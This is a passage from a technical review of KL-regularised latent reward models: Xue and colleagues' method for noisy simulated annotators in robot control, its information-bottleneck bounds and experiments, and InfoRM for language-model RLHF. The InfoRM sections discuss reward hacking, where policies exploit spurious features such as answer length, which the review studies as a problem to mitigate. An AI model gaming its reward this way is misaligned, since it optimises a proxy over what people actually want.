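Xue and colleagues start from the idea that predicted rewards should be corrected before the agent learns from them. In their preprint, they warn that the obvious correction, adding bonuses and penalties as in reward shaping, usually introduces side effects and inconsistencies of its own. In the published version, they add that choosing these bonuses and penalties can be as hard as designing the reward itself.

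Suppose mistaken labels have raised the reward model's score for stumbling. To fix this by hand, a developer would have to know that the score is too high, and by how much. Preference-based learning exists because developers usually lack that kind of knowledge. A penalty on the latent space applies the same formula to every step, so it works without this knowledge but can't single out the scores that are wrong.

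*PEARL* (2023), a method for robotic manipulation, starts from the observation that changing one label sharply changes the direction in which training pushes that pair's rewards. Its reward model outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and the loss uses both without drawing samples. In Xue and colleagues' model, the noise enters earlier, in the latent space, and the decoder determines how much of it reaches the reward.

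### What the reference point fixes

To stop the scores from shifting at every refit, Xue and colleagues keep the reward model's latent space close to a reference distribution that stays fixed while the policy, labels and scores change during training. The KL term pulls every mean towards 0 and every spread towards 1, whatever the labels are. The pull on a mean grows in proportion to its distance from 0, whereas the slope of the preference loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however wrong the prediction. For a given decoder, this limits how far a single bad label can move a latent mean before the two forces balance.

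Xue and colleagues conclude that the encoder's training has a "fixed direction". That is true of the penalty, but it doesn't determine what any direction in the latent space stands for. Suppose early labels favour fast running and later ones smooth running. A standard Gaussian is symmetric, so the encoder could place fast running on either side of 0, and the decoder could give either side the higher reward. Reflecting every latent vector and adjusting the decoder to match leaves both terms of the loss unchanged.

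The reference point therefore can't keep the score of fast running from changing. It limits how much the decoder's inputs can differ from each other, so the refit has less room to rearrange their scores when new labels contradict old ones.

### The penalty as a limit on information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in nats here. I(X;Z) is the information that the latent vector Z carries about the input X. It is zero when the encoder gives every input the same distribution. Let p(z) be the distribution of latent vectors over all inputs together. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) inside the logarithm splits the mean KL divergence into two parts:

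$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_c &= \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{r(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\right]\\ &= I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The second part is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the information that the latent vector keeps. The penalty equals this information only if the latent vectors of all inputs, pooled together, follow the reference distribution exactly.

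For example, take two equally common inputs that the encoder places at +1 and −1 with spread 1. The mean KL divergence is 0.50 nats. About 0.34 nats of that is information about the input, and the other 0.16 is the divergence of the two Gaussians' mixture from a standard Gaussian. If the encoder instead placed every input at 2 with the same spread, the mean KL divergence would be 2 nats, but the encoding would carry no information about the input.

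Both versions of the paper say that minimising the penalty is "equivalent" to minimising the mutual information, but their proofs show only that the penalty is an upper bound on it. A small mean KL divergence in a trained model therefore guarantees that the latent space carries little information, but the latent space may also carry little information when the divergence is large. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which uses the same penalty in a reward model for language models, presents it as an upper bound and traces it to 2016 work by Alemi and colleagues.

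The bound connects the method to the information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps what predicts the label and penalises all other information about the input. The objective is to maximise I(Z;Y) minus a multiple of I(X;Z), where Y is the label. Both quantities are hard to compute, so the preference loss provides a lower bound on I(Z;Y) and the KL term provides the upper bound on I(X;Z). *InfoRM* (2024) derives its reward model for language models from this objective, using the standard Gaussian in place of the unknown p(z). Xue and colleagues start from a concern with fluctuating rewards and arrive at nearly the same loss, mentioning mutual information only in the remark.

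### How strong a constraint of 100 is

Developers usually keep φ small so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the labels. Xue and colleagues set it to 100 in all six of their tasks, and report that performance improved as they raised it from 1 to 10 to 100, which they call counterintuitive. The paper doesn't calculate how strong this constraint is, but we can work it out from the loss function.

A reward model that scores every step the same predicts 0.5 for every comparison, so its preference loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Its scores don't depend on the input, so its latent distributions can match the reference exactly, which makes the penalty zero. The lowest possible total loss is therefore at most ln 2. Since the preference loss can't be negative, φ times the mean KL divergence is also at most ln 2 at the optimum. With φ = 100, the mean KL divergence is at most 0.0069 nats per step.

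That is very little. In one dimension with a standard deviation of 1, it allows the mean to be at most 0.12 away from 0. Someone guessing from one latent vector whether the mean was +0.12 or −0.12 would be right 55% of the time.

However, a label covers two whole segments, which contain 100 latent vectors if each segment has 50 steps. Suppose the encoder places every step of the better segment at +0.12 and every step of the worse one at −0.12. The weak signals accumulate, and the better segment has the higher summed reward 88% of the time.

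The strength of the constraint is easier to judge as a weight on the KL divergence summed over a comparison. If the code averages the KL divergence over steps, as the formula implies, this weight is w = φ/(2H), where H is the number of steps in a segment. Xue and colleagues don't state H, but they take their other settings from PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues used two segment lengths in the PEBBLE experiments, and Lee, Smith and colleagues used a different one for manipulation tasks in B-Pref.

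| Setting | Steps per segment | Steps per comparison | Weight w at φ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, PEBBLE and B-Pref | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Manipulation, B-Pref | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| Manipulation, PEBBLE | 10 | 20 | 5 |

So a φ of 100 on these tasks is not a hundred times as strong as a φ of 1 in a reward model that sums the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses one latent vector per chatbot answer and adds the KL divergences of the two answers being compared. Its constraint strength corresponds to w.

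Even a weight of 1 is severe. In the example above, the summed KL divergence is 0.69 nats and the preference loss is about 0.28, for a total of 0.97. The constant reward costs only 0.69. No other encoder can do better than the constant reward at this weight, for three reasons:

- The preference loss is at least ln 2 minus the information that the latent vectors carry about the label.
- The latent vectors carry no more information about the label than about the segments, because the encoder never sees the label.
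- The information about the segments is at most the summed KL divergence, by the bound derived above.

Writing S for the summed KL divergence, these combine to

$$wS + \mathcal{L}_s \;\ge\; \ln 2 + (w-1)\,S$$

When w is above 1, any departure from the reference distribution raises the total loss above ln 2. When w equals 1, an informative latent space can at best match the constant reward's loss. The true minimum of the loss would then be a form of posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the latent variable, so the variable carries no information.

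Yet the agents that Xue and colleagues trained with φ = 100 learned their tasks, which they couldn't have done from a constant reward. So either training stopped well short of the minimum or one of the assumptions is wrong.

For locomotion, incomplete training is a plausible explanation. At w = 1, the loss is almost flat near the constant reward. If the same kind of encoder used only 0.1 nats per comparison, the total loss would exceed ln 2 by less than 0.01, so training would do little to remove the signal. The sampled latent vectors would identify the better segment only about two-thirds of the time, but their means would still rank good steps above bad ones. Reinforcement learning averages over many steps, so it could recover that ranking from noisy rewards.

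This explanation is much weaker for manipulation. At w = 5, each nat of KL divergence adds at least 4 nats more to the loss than it can remove. The code may also have averaged the KL divergence over the K latent dimensions, which is easy to do and would divide w by K. With 16 dimensions, w would be 0.06 for locomotion and 0.31 for PEBBLE's manipulation setting, and an informative latent space could lower the total loss in both. The segments may also have been longer than PEBBLE's. The paper doesn't report K or how the KL divergence was averaged, and it links to no code. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore choose φ by experiment instead of copying the reported value.

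### Does a narrower range of rewards steady the learning?

Xue and colleagues argue that a large φ helps because a strong constraint makes the latent distributions of different inputs similar, which narrows the range of predicted rewards. A policy depends on relative rewards, not absolute ones, so in their view a smaller range can make learning more accurate and stable.

To check this, they scored 100,000 state–action pairs from different stages of training on Cheetah_run, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The rewards lay between −0.6 and 0.15 with φ = 1, and between −0.5 and 0 with φ = 100. The range shrank only from 0.75 to 0.5, although φ was a hundred times larger. If they scored the pairs with randomly drawn latent vectors, part of each range would be sampling noise.

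The explanation also has a logical gap. If only relative rewards matter, multiplying every reward by two-thirds should not make a fluctuating reward model any steadier, because the ranking of policies by expected return and the ratio between real and spurious reward differences would stay the same.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses to train the policy, complicates this. It maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, scaled by a number called the temperature. Shrinking the rewards by a third has the same effect on the best policy as raising the temperature by half. The agent explores more and reacts less strongly to each change in the reward, which might well make learning steadier. But Lee and colleagues list 0.1 as the initial temperature, which suggests that the algorithm adjusts it during training, and this would cancel much of the effect.

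Merely bounding the rewards isn't enough either, since PEBBLE did poorly with wrong labels in B-Pref despite its tanh function.

A second observation from the same test fits the results better. Xue and colleagues report that the predictions became more distinct as φ rose, with high rewards going only to really good state–action pairs. Rescaling can't change the shape of the reward function this way. The change could happen if the constraint removed small differences among mediocre behaviours but kept the large difference between those and good ones. Noisy labels would then have fewer small differences to reverse at each refit. However, the evidence comes from one task, and Xue and colleagues judged the predictions "more distinct" from a plot without measuring the difference.

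Two further tests could settle the matter. One would shrink PEBBLE's rewards to the same range without adding a latent space. The other would measure, at each value of φ, how much the score of the same state and action changes between refits. Xue and colleagues varied the constraint, the ensemble and the number of annotators, but not the reward scale alone.

### What the constraint can and cannot remove

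Every difference between inputs that the encoder passes on adds to the penalty, so training preserves a pattern only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that increase. If the labels follow one pattern, such as a preference for the faster segment, with probability 1 − ε and go against it otherwise, each nat of information about the segments yields at most (1 − 2ε)² nats about the label, by a standard result in information theory. With plentiful labels, keeping the pattern therefore no longer lowers the total loss once the penalty's weight w reaches (1 − 2ε)².

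| Labels that follow the pattern | Weight at which the pattern stops paying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.04 |

Weakly supported detail therefore disappears first as the regularisation weight increases. An accidental correlation that holds in 60% of labels disappears at a weight sixteen times smaller than the weight needed to remove a pattern that holds in 90%. This is the argument for the method, since many chance patterns in a small set of noisy labels have weak support.

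The table assumes that the encoder can't distinguish mislabelled comparisons from correct ones. A flexible encoder could memorise a mistake by moving that segment's latent vectors to the other side of 0. The KL divergence is the same at +0.12 as at −0.12, so the penalty doesn't discourage this. How well the model resists individual mistakes depends on whether the network gives similar steps similar latent vectors. If it does, a wrong label on one stumble has to outweigh the correct labels on other stumbles. Where the data contain no similar steps, the constraint can weaken a mistake but can't correct it.

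A bias that most labels share has strong support, so the constraint removes it last. Suppose nearly all annotators judge a clip by its ending. The rule "prefer the segment that ends well" might match 90% of their labels, while the standard they would endorse on reflection, which counts the whole clip, matches 70%. Taken separately, the whole-clip standard is no longer worth encoding once the weight φ reaches 0.16, and the ending rule once it reaches 0.64. Between those values, raising φ would produce a steadier reward function that depends more completely on endings.

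Real disagreement is a different problem. The encoder's input doesn't include who gave the label, so no value of φ can make the model represent two groups. If one annotator in ten wants the opposite of what the others want, the weight at which encoding the majority's pattern stops reducing the loss falls from 1 to 0.64, just as it would with a 10% error rate.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) attributes this limit to the standard Bradley–Terry model's assumption that all annotators share one reward function. The paper's own latent variable represents the annotator, not the behaviour. *MaxMin-RLHF* derives an impossibility result for aligning a language model to diverse preferences with a single reward model. The result still applies when that single model has a KL penalty.

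The table also shows what happens when annotators disagree. If 60% prefer speed and 40% prefer gentleness, the pattern has as little support as an accidental correlation, and a weight of 0.04 removes it. An ordinary reward model would score speed slightly higher, by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The constrained model would score the two equally, and the robot's movement would depend on other features. That may be fairer to the 40%, but nobody chose it, and the finished reward model doesn't record that annotators disagreed.

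A preference can also be rare because the situation it concerns is rare. Suppose that a robot arm tips over a glass in one of the two segments in 1% of comparisons, that everyone then prefers the other segment, and that annotators otherwise choose at random. Knowing about the glass reduces the average preference loss by at most 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.007 nats. The encoder would need 0.056 nats per comparison to convey whether a glass tipped over, and another 0.007 to convey in which segment. Encoding this information therefore lowers the total loss only when w is below roughly 0.1, even though the labels about the glass are always correct.

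The latent space is more likely to retain information about the glass when other features already predict the remaining comparisons, because a model that ignores the glass then makes confident mistakes, which incur a high loss. But only ten in 1,000 comparisons would involve a tipped glass, while an annotator who errs one time in ten would supply about a hundred wrong labels. The preference loss gives a tipped-glass comparison no more weight than a wrong label.

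## What the experiments with simulated annotators showed

Xue and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, with scripts in place of human annotators. It outperformed PEBBLE on all six and came close to an oracle's results on five. But every script judged by the same true reward, so the experiments measure how well the method handles mistakes, not how well it handles people who want different things.

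### Six tasks and a hundred scripted annotators

Three of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of physics simulations. A two-legged robot walks (Walker), another runs (Cheetah), and a four-legged robot walks (Quadruped). DMControl gives at most 1 point of reward per step for 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is 1,000. The other three tasks come from Meta-world, where a robot arm presses a button (Button Press), hammers in a nail (Hammer) or sweeps an object into a hole (Sweep Into). These tasks are scored by success rate.

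The agent never received the true reward. For each task, Xue and colleagues generated 100 annotators with B-Pref's formula, drawing four settings at random for each annotator.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality β | ∞, 1 or 5 | Lower values cause more errors on close pairs |
| Discount γ | Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | Lower values put more weight on the end of the segment |
| Mistake rate ε | Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | Probability of reversing the answer |
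| Equality threshold | Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | Largest reward difference that counts as a tie |

Each feedback session used 256 randomly chosen pairs of segments. Every annotator was equally likely to be the one who answered, so each labelled between two and three pairs per session on average. The other settings were the same as PEBBLE's, φ was 100, and the results are averages over five runs. The paper doesn't give the total number of labels.

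Xue and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an oracle, PEBBLE with the hundred annotators, and their own method with the same hundred. They treat the first as an upper bound, though not a strict one, because in B-Pref's four-legged walking task PEBBLE did better with an annotator who marks some pairs as ties than with the oracle. They don't describe running their own method with an oracle. If the latent space also helps an agent learn from perfect labels, part of the method's gain over PEBBLE doesn't come from handling the annotators' errors.

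### Results by task

| Task | PEBBLE with the hundred annotators | The new method with the same annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | About half the oracle's score of 1,000 | Almost the same as the oracle |
| Cheetah | Far below the oracle | Near 600, slightly below the oracle |
| Quadruped | Fails to learn a usable policy | Near-optimal |
| Button Press | Well below the new method | Close to the oracle |
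| Hammer | Well below the new method | Close to the oracle |
| Sweep Into | Below the new method | Better, but still short of the oracle |

Other researchers have confirmed that errors hurt PEBBLE. *STRAPPER*, a 2023 paper on learning from unlabelled segments, found plain PEBBLE *STRAPPER* (2023) "brittle and sensitive" to noisy simulated labels, especially at high noise levels. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran PEBBLE on the same six tasks and flipped a fixed share of an oracle's labels at random. Its average scores on the DMControl tasks were:

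| Task | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| Cheetah | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Quadruped | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |

The average mistake rate in Xue and colleagues' crowd is 10%, so the first column is the best comparison. PEBBLE fails on Quadruped in both papers. On Walker, it lost about half its score in Xue and colleagues' experiment, while a loss that large required flipping 20% to 30% of the labels in the later paper. On Cheetah, plain PEBBLE with 10% of labels flipped scored slightly higher in the later paper than Xue and colleagues report for their full method.

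The experiments aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons for Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped, but we don't know how many the earlier experiments used. Xue and colleagues' annotators also make errors other than flipping their answers. A randomly chosen annotator with γ = 1 gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when the true rewards of a pair differ by 5, 13% when they differ by 2, and 22% when they differ by 0.5 (we calculated these rates from the settings above). Short-sightedness makes pairs look even closer, so that a difference of 5 spread evenly over 50 steps shrinks to about 1 for an annotator with γ = 0.9.

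So the real error rate was above 10%, perhaps well above it early in training, when most segments are equally poor. That could explain the Walker result, but it doesn't obviously explain the Cheetah result, since PEBBLE still scored 584 there with 20% of the labels flipped. Quadruped is stronger evidence for the method, because PEBBLE failed on it in both sets of experiments.

### Raising the constraint

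Xue and colleagues varied φ on all six tasks to find out how much the KL term contributes, and performance rose with φ on every task. On Cheetah the score was about 200 at φ = 1, about 400 at φ = 10 and near 600 at φ = 100. This is the best evidence that the constraint itself matters, since the architecture stayed the same. The constraint can't fully explain the method's performance, because on Walker the full method did clearly worse with a single reward model than with an ensemble.

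In Li and colleagues' PEBBLE runs on Walker and Cheetah, the standard deviation across five runs ranged from 55 to 281 points. A difference of 200 points between two five-run averages is nearly six standard errors if the standard deviation is 55, but about one if it is 281. The same trend on six tasks is much harder to attribute to chance than any single step on Cheetah.

The score at φ = 1, about 200, is lower than Li and colleagues' PEBBLE achieved on Cheetah with 40% of its labels flipped. If that comparison held under identical conditions, a weakly constrained latent space would be worse than none, and some of the gain from raising φ would come from repairing damage caused by the new architecture. One possible cause of that damage is the random draw of the latent vector, which adds noise to every reward.

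Comparing the full method with a plain PEBBLE model that has the same annotators is therefore more informative than looking at the size of the improvement from φ = 1 to φ = 100. The full method beat the plain model.

Raising φ affected the latent space as well as the range of predicted rewards. Xue and colleagues plotted the latent vectors from Cheetah with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The plot looked more compact at high φ, which they interpret as a sign of a more concise representation. But t-SNE doesn't preserve overall distances or densities, so a compact plot is weak evidence of a compact latent space. The average KL divergence at each φ, which is already computed during training, would have measured compactness directly.

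### One true reward, one averaged annotator

The word "diverse" in the paper's title refers to the different ways the simulated annotators make mistakes. Xue and colleagues state that the annotators' preferences are "calculated from ground truth rewards", which makes it possible to score the agent. All hundred annotators would give the same answers if they had enough time, took enough care and paid attention to the whole clip.

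The simulated annotators err in fairly similar directions. None is wrong more often than right when two clips clearly differ. The short-sighted annotators all give more weight to the end of a clip, and differ only in how much. Averaging over them can't remove that bias, but the bias probably does little harm in walking and running, where the last few steps of a steady gait look much like the rest.

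Ties hardly matter either. A 50-step segment in DMControl can earn up to 50 points, and no annotator calls a tie when two segments differ by more than 0.2 points. Under B-Pref's rule, this threshold would reach 5 for an agent with a perfect score.

The reward model isn't given the annotators' identities. If the algorithm picks an annotator afresh for every question, the hundred simulated annotators are equivalent, for any method that ignores identities, to one annotator who redraws all four settings before each answer. This averaged annotator still favours the better segment whenever the difference is clear, so a single reward function can recover the right order from enough labels. Nearly all the minority answers in this experiment are wrong, so it suits a method that suppresses them.

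*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of PEBBLE that does use annotators' identities. It learns one trust value per annotator and multiplies the reward difference by that value. If the value is positive, the model uses the annotator's answers as given. If it is near zero, the model gives them almost no weight, and if it is negative, the model reverses them. Each simulated crowd had three reliable annotators and a fourth who either answered at random or systematically preferred the worse segment.

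We can calculate how much it helps, in each crowd, to know which annotator gave a label. The table shows how much information one label carries about which segment is better, for pairs so far apart that the reliable annotators make no errors. A perfect label carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The last column assumes that the learner already knows how each annotator behaves.

| Crowd | Wrong labels after pooling | Information without identity | Information with identity |
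|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues' hundred | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.39 nats |
| Three reliable, one random | 12.5% | 0.32 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 25% | 0.13 nats | 0.69 nats |

Knowing which of Xue and colleagues' annotators gave a label adds about 6% to the label's worth. They lost little by discarding identities, but only because their annotators are so alike. When one annotator in four gives reversed answers, knowing who gave a label makes it worth five times as much.

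Hosseini and colleagues' results follow the same order. On Sweep Into with the reversed annotator, PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero and their method reached about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. With the random annotator, all the methods they tested learned the task and the differences were smaller. The crowd with the random annotator produces about as many wrong labels as Xue and colleagues' crowd, which again suggests that plain PEBBLE is less fragile at this noise level than the 2023 results imply.

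Trust values work only when reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. In a synthetic test with one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the stabilised version of the method learned the reversed reward in all 200 runs.

### One, ten and a hundred annotators

Xue and colleagues also ran Cheetah with different numbers of annotators. Both PEBBLE and the new method did worse than the oracle with one annotator. The new method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and its lead was larger with a hundred. They conclude that the method suits situations where preferences are diverse, since a single annotator's labels are "not diverse but just partially correct".

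This is hard to accept, because if the algorithm picks annotators afresh for each question, a larger crowd doesn't make the labels any more contradictory on average. It only makes the average error rate more predictable. A single annotator's mistake rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 20%. The mean of ten such rates usually falls between 6% and 14%, and the mean of a hundred between 9% and 11%.

The single-annotator result therefore depends heavily on which annotator was drawn. An annotator with β = ∞ and a 2% mistake rate makes so few errors that a robust method has almost nothing to correct, whereas one with β = 1 and an 18% mistake rate is less reliable than the crowd. The paper doesn't report the annotator's settings or whether all five runs used the same annotator.

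The paper says that each annotator "has the same probability of being selected for annotation", which could also mean that one annotator answered all 256 questions in a session. The number of annotators would then matter, because each session's labels would share one set of faults and the next session's labels would have different ones. The fixed reference distribution is meant to dampen this kind of shift between refits of the reward model.

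A control with a single simulated annotator who redraws the four settings before every answer would show whether the method's lead over PEBBLE depends on the number of annotators. If the lead were as large as it is with a hundred annotators, the number would not matter.

### The same labels with a minority in the crowd

If ten of a hundred annotators wanted the exact opposite of what the rest want, and all of them labelled without error, the ten's labels would look the same as mistakes in 10% of the labels, and the robot would walk the same way. A score close to 1,000 on Walker would then mean that the robot walked almost exactly as the other ninety wanted, and against the wishes of the ten.

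The experiments could not show this, because they measure performance only by the one reward that the majority shares. A test of real disagreement would need at least two true rewards, such as one for speed and one for smoothness, and would have to report the return under each one separately.

Xue and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. They call their method "orthogonal" to ones that capture different intentions in a crowd. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefMoE* that a single reward model fitted to conflicting labels has to average incompatible signals. They instead train several reward models and combine them differently for each stretch of behaviour. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, all the labels were more or less accurate reports of one reward, so there were no incompatible signals to average.

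### Stronger baselines, real people and reruns

PEBBLE does nothing to handle wrong labels except average its ensemble, so it is easy to beat on this test. A stronger baseline would have assumed that some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. They assumed 10% random answers, which is equivalent to 5% flipped labels because half of all random answers are right by chance. Doubling this to 20% random answers, or 10% flips, would have matched the average mistake rate in the simulated crowd. It would have needed one extra line in the loss function, with no encoder or KL term.

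*RIME*, one of the later methods designed for wrong labels, targets randomly flipped labels. It appeared in February 2024, three months before Xue and colleagues last revised their preprint, but the final version still compares their method only with PEBBLE. The preprint's results show that latent-space regularisation is much better than no protection against wrong labels, but not that it is better than a simpler kind.

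No people took part in the experiments. In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the whole field for relying on simulated annotators. These are scripts that need the true reward to give their preferences, so they don't exist for the unsolved real problems where learned rewards are most needed.

Human labels can also be much further from the official reward than any of the hundred scripts. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices with the official reward in two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. People who guessed would contradict the reward half the time, so the 60% rate is weak evidence that they were judging by something else, though the paper calls the disagreement noise. Either way, a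 method that recovered the majority view from those labels would move away from the official reward and so fail by the standard of Xue and colleagues' experiments.

A short literature search found no independent rerun of the method and no later paper that uses it as a baseline. Li and colleagues come closest, as they discuss the method in their review of earlier work and test four other algorithms on the same six tasks. They describe it as focusing on diverse annotators and not on robustness to noise, but that distinction is doubtful because every difference between the simulated annotators is a form of noise. Hosseini and colleagues also study several annotators with PEBBLE, but they neither run the method nor cite it.

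The evidence for its performance therefore still comes only from one team's five runs per task. Anyone rerunning the experiments would have to guess the total number of labels and the size of the latent space. Quadruped would be the most informative task to start with, because PEBBLE has failed on it in two separate studies and the reported recovery is largest there.

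## Latent regularisation in reward models for language models

Other groups have put a penalty like Xue and colleagues' into reward models for language models, where most of the comparisons come from people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is preference-based reinforcement learning applied to a language model. Developers first train the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train a reward model on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they use the fine-tuned model as the policy and train it with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

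The reward model is a language model with a new output layer that gives a score instead of predicting the next word. The vectors the network computes before this layer are its hidden states. InfoRM limits how much information passes from the hidden states to the score, while GRM trains the hidden states to remain usable for generating text.

### InfoRM's objective

InfoRM places a Gaussian latent vector Z between the language model and the score. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues set out to maximise

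$$I(Z;Y) - \phi\, I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

where X is the pair of answers with their prompt and Y is the label. The second term is the information about the answers that Z holds beyond what the label reveals. Since Z depends on the label only through the answers, this term equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). A latent vector that carried only information about the label would therefore incur no penalty, however large φ was.

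The loss used in training is less selective. It replaces the second term with the KL bound on I(X;Z), which counts useful information too:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\hat r(z_w) - \hat r(z_l)\big)\right] + \phi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $z_w$ and $z_l$ are latent vectors drawn for them, and $\hat r$ is the decoder's score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns a reward gap u into a Bradley–Terry probability.

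This is almost the same loss that Xue and colleagues used for robots, but the setting differs in several ways.

| | Simulated control | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| One latent vector for | Each time step | Each whole answer |
| Encoder | Two small networks | A language model with an extra output layer |
| Covariance of the latent vector | Full matrix | Diagonal, so the dimensions vary independently |
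| Comparisons | New ones throughout training | A fixed dataset |
| Main target | Scores that shift between refits | Reliance on spurious features |

With one latent vector per answer, weak signals can't accumulate over a hundred steps.

The fixed dataset matters more because InfoRM's reward model gets no new comparisons to correct its mistakes as the policy changes. It has to score answers unlike any in its training data, and a feature that predicted the labels in that data may become misleading once the policy exploits it.

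Length is the standard example. Annotators often favour detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to favour long ones whether or not they are more detailed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other such features, including the number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks and words shared between the question and the answer.

The bottleneck can remove length and keep quality only if length predicts the labels less well than quality does. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and the more accurate one wins 75%. A φ of 0.1 would then remove only length, by the calculation used for the robots. If annotators liked length enough that the longer answer also won 75% of comparisons, no value of φ would remove length and keep accuracy.

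### A test against a gold reward model

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation. They replaced human annotators with a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on the chatbot Vicuna. Researchers call this a gold reward model because they treat its scores as the truth. It ranked pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions, and Miao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the rankings. In a second version of the dataset, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. They then used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on each learned reward.

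With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the learned score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, and mislabelled pairs made training much less stable. With InfoRM, both scores rose steadily, with or without the mislabelled pairs. When the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset, its final gold score stayed fairly stable with InfoRM but dropped sharply with the standard model.

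RLHF often uses another KL penalty, which acts on the policy instead of the reward model. It lowers the reward when the policy's answers become improbable under the fine-tuned model that training started from. This limits how far the policy can drift, whatever the cause. In the simulation with mislabelled pairs, raising the policy penalty to 0.001 made the standard reward model more stable, but larger values reduced the final gold score. InfoRM did better than the standard model at every setting tested.

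### InfoRM with GPT-4 as judge

The larger test is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the October 2025 extension of the work. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They ran PPO on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to test prompts, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first.

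The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Standard reward model, helpful | Standard reward model, harmless | Standard plus policy penalty, helpful | Standard plus policy penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 won, 13.9 lost | 63.6 won, 7.6 lost | 64.4 won, 9.9 lost | 34.9 won, 28.4 lost |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 won, 8.6 lost | 68.6 won, 9.5 lost | 70.5 won, 9.1 lost | 37.6 won, 32.9 lost |
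| Llama3-8B | 40.5 won, 20.1 lost | 69.2 won, 6.5 lost | 63.1 won, 12.1 lost | 25.1 won, 27.3 lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 won, 13.4 lost | 69.7 won, 5.9 lost | 62.1 won, 14.7 lost | 29.7 won, 37.8 lost |

InfoRM beat the unprotected standard model by a wide margin in every comparison. On helpfulness, it also beat the standard model with a policy penalty. On harmlessness, it beat that penalised model with two language models but lost with the other two, and its average lead across all four was only 0.2 points (our arithmetic). The 2.2-point loss with Llama3-8B could be chance, since it would be about one standard error even with 1,000 test prompts. The loss with Qwen2.5-7B is larger, and InfoRM also lost with both models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts.

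The two kinds of penalty probably have different weaknesses. With InfoRM, win rates on harmlessness still declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attribute to residual reward hacking. A policy penalty prevents this by keeping answers close to those of the starting model, but it also blocks real improvements. That would explain why, with Llama3-8B, InfoRM's lead over the standard model on helpfulness was much larger when the standard model was used with the policy penalty than without it.

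These results look less favourable than those from 2024. On harmlessness, InfoRM beat the standard model with a policy penalty by 44.3% to 11.4% in the earlier experiments with Vicuna-7B. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports almost the same figures for a setting with twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which it describes as having a lower risk of reward hacking. The 2024 advantage on harmlessness may therefore depend on that easier mix of prompts.

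The main tables don't compare InfoRM with a standard reward model when both use the same policy penalty. That comparison would show how much the bottleneck adds to the penalty, which many developers already use. The tables do compare InfoRM with other methods for making reward models more robust, and its lead over these is smaller. On helpfulness with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 34.8% and lost 22.0% against an ensemble that averaged its members' scores. In 2024, InfoRM combined with an ensemble beat the ensemble by more than InfoRM alone did, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

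### Accuracy and answer length

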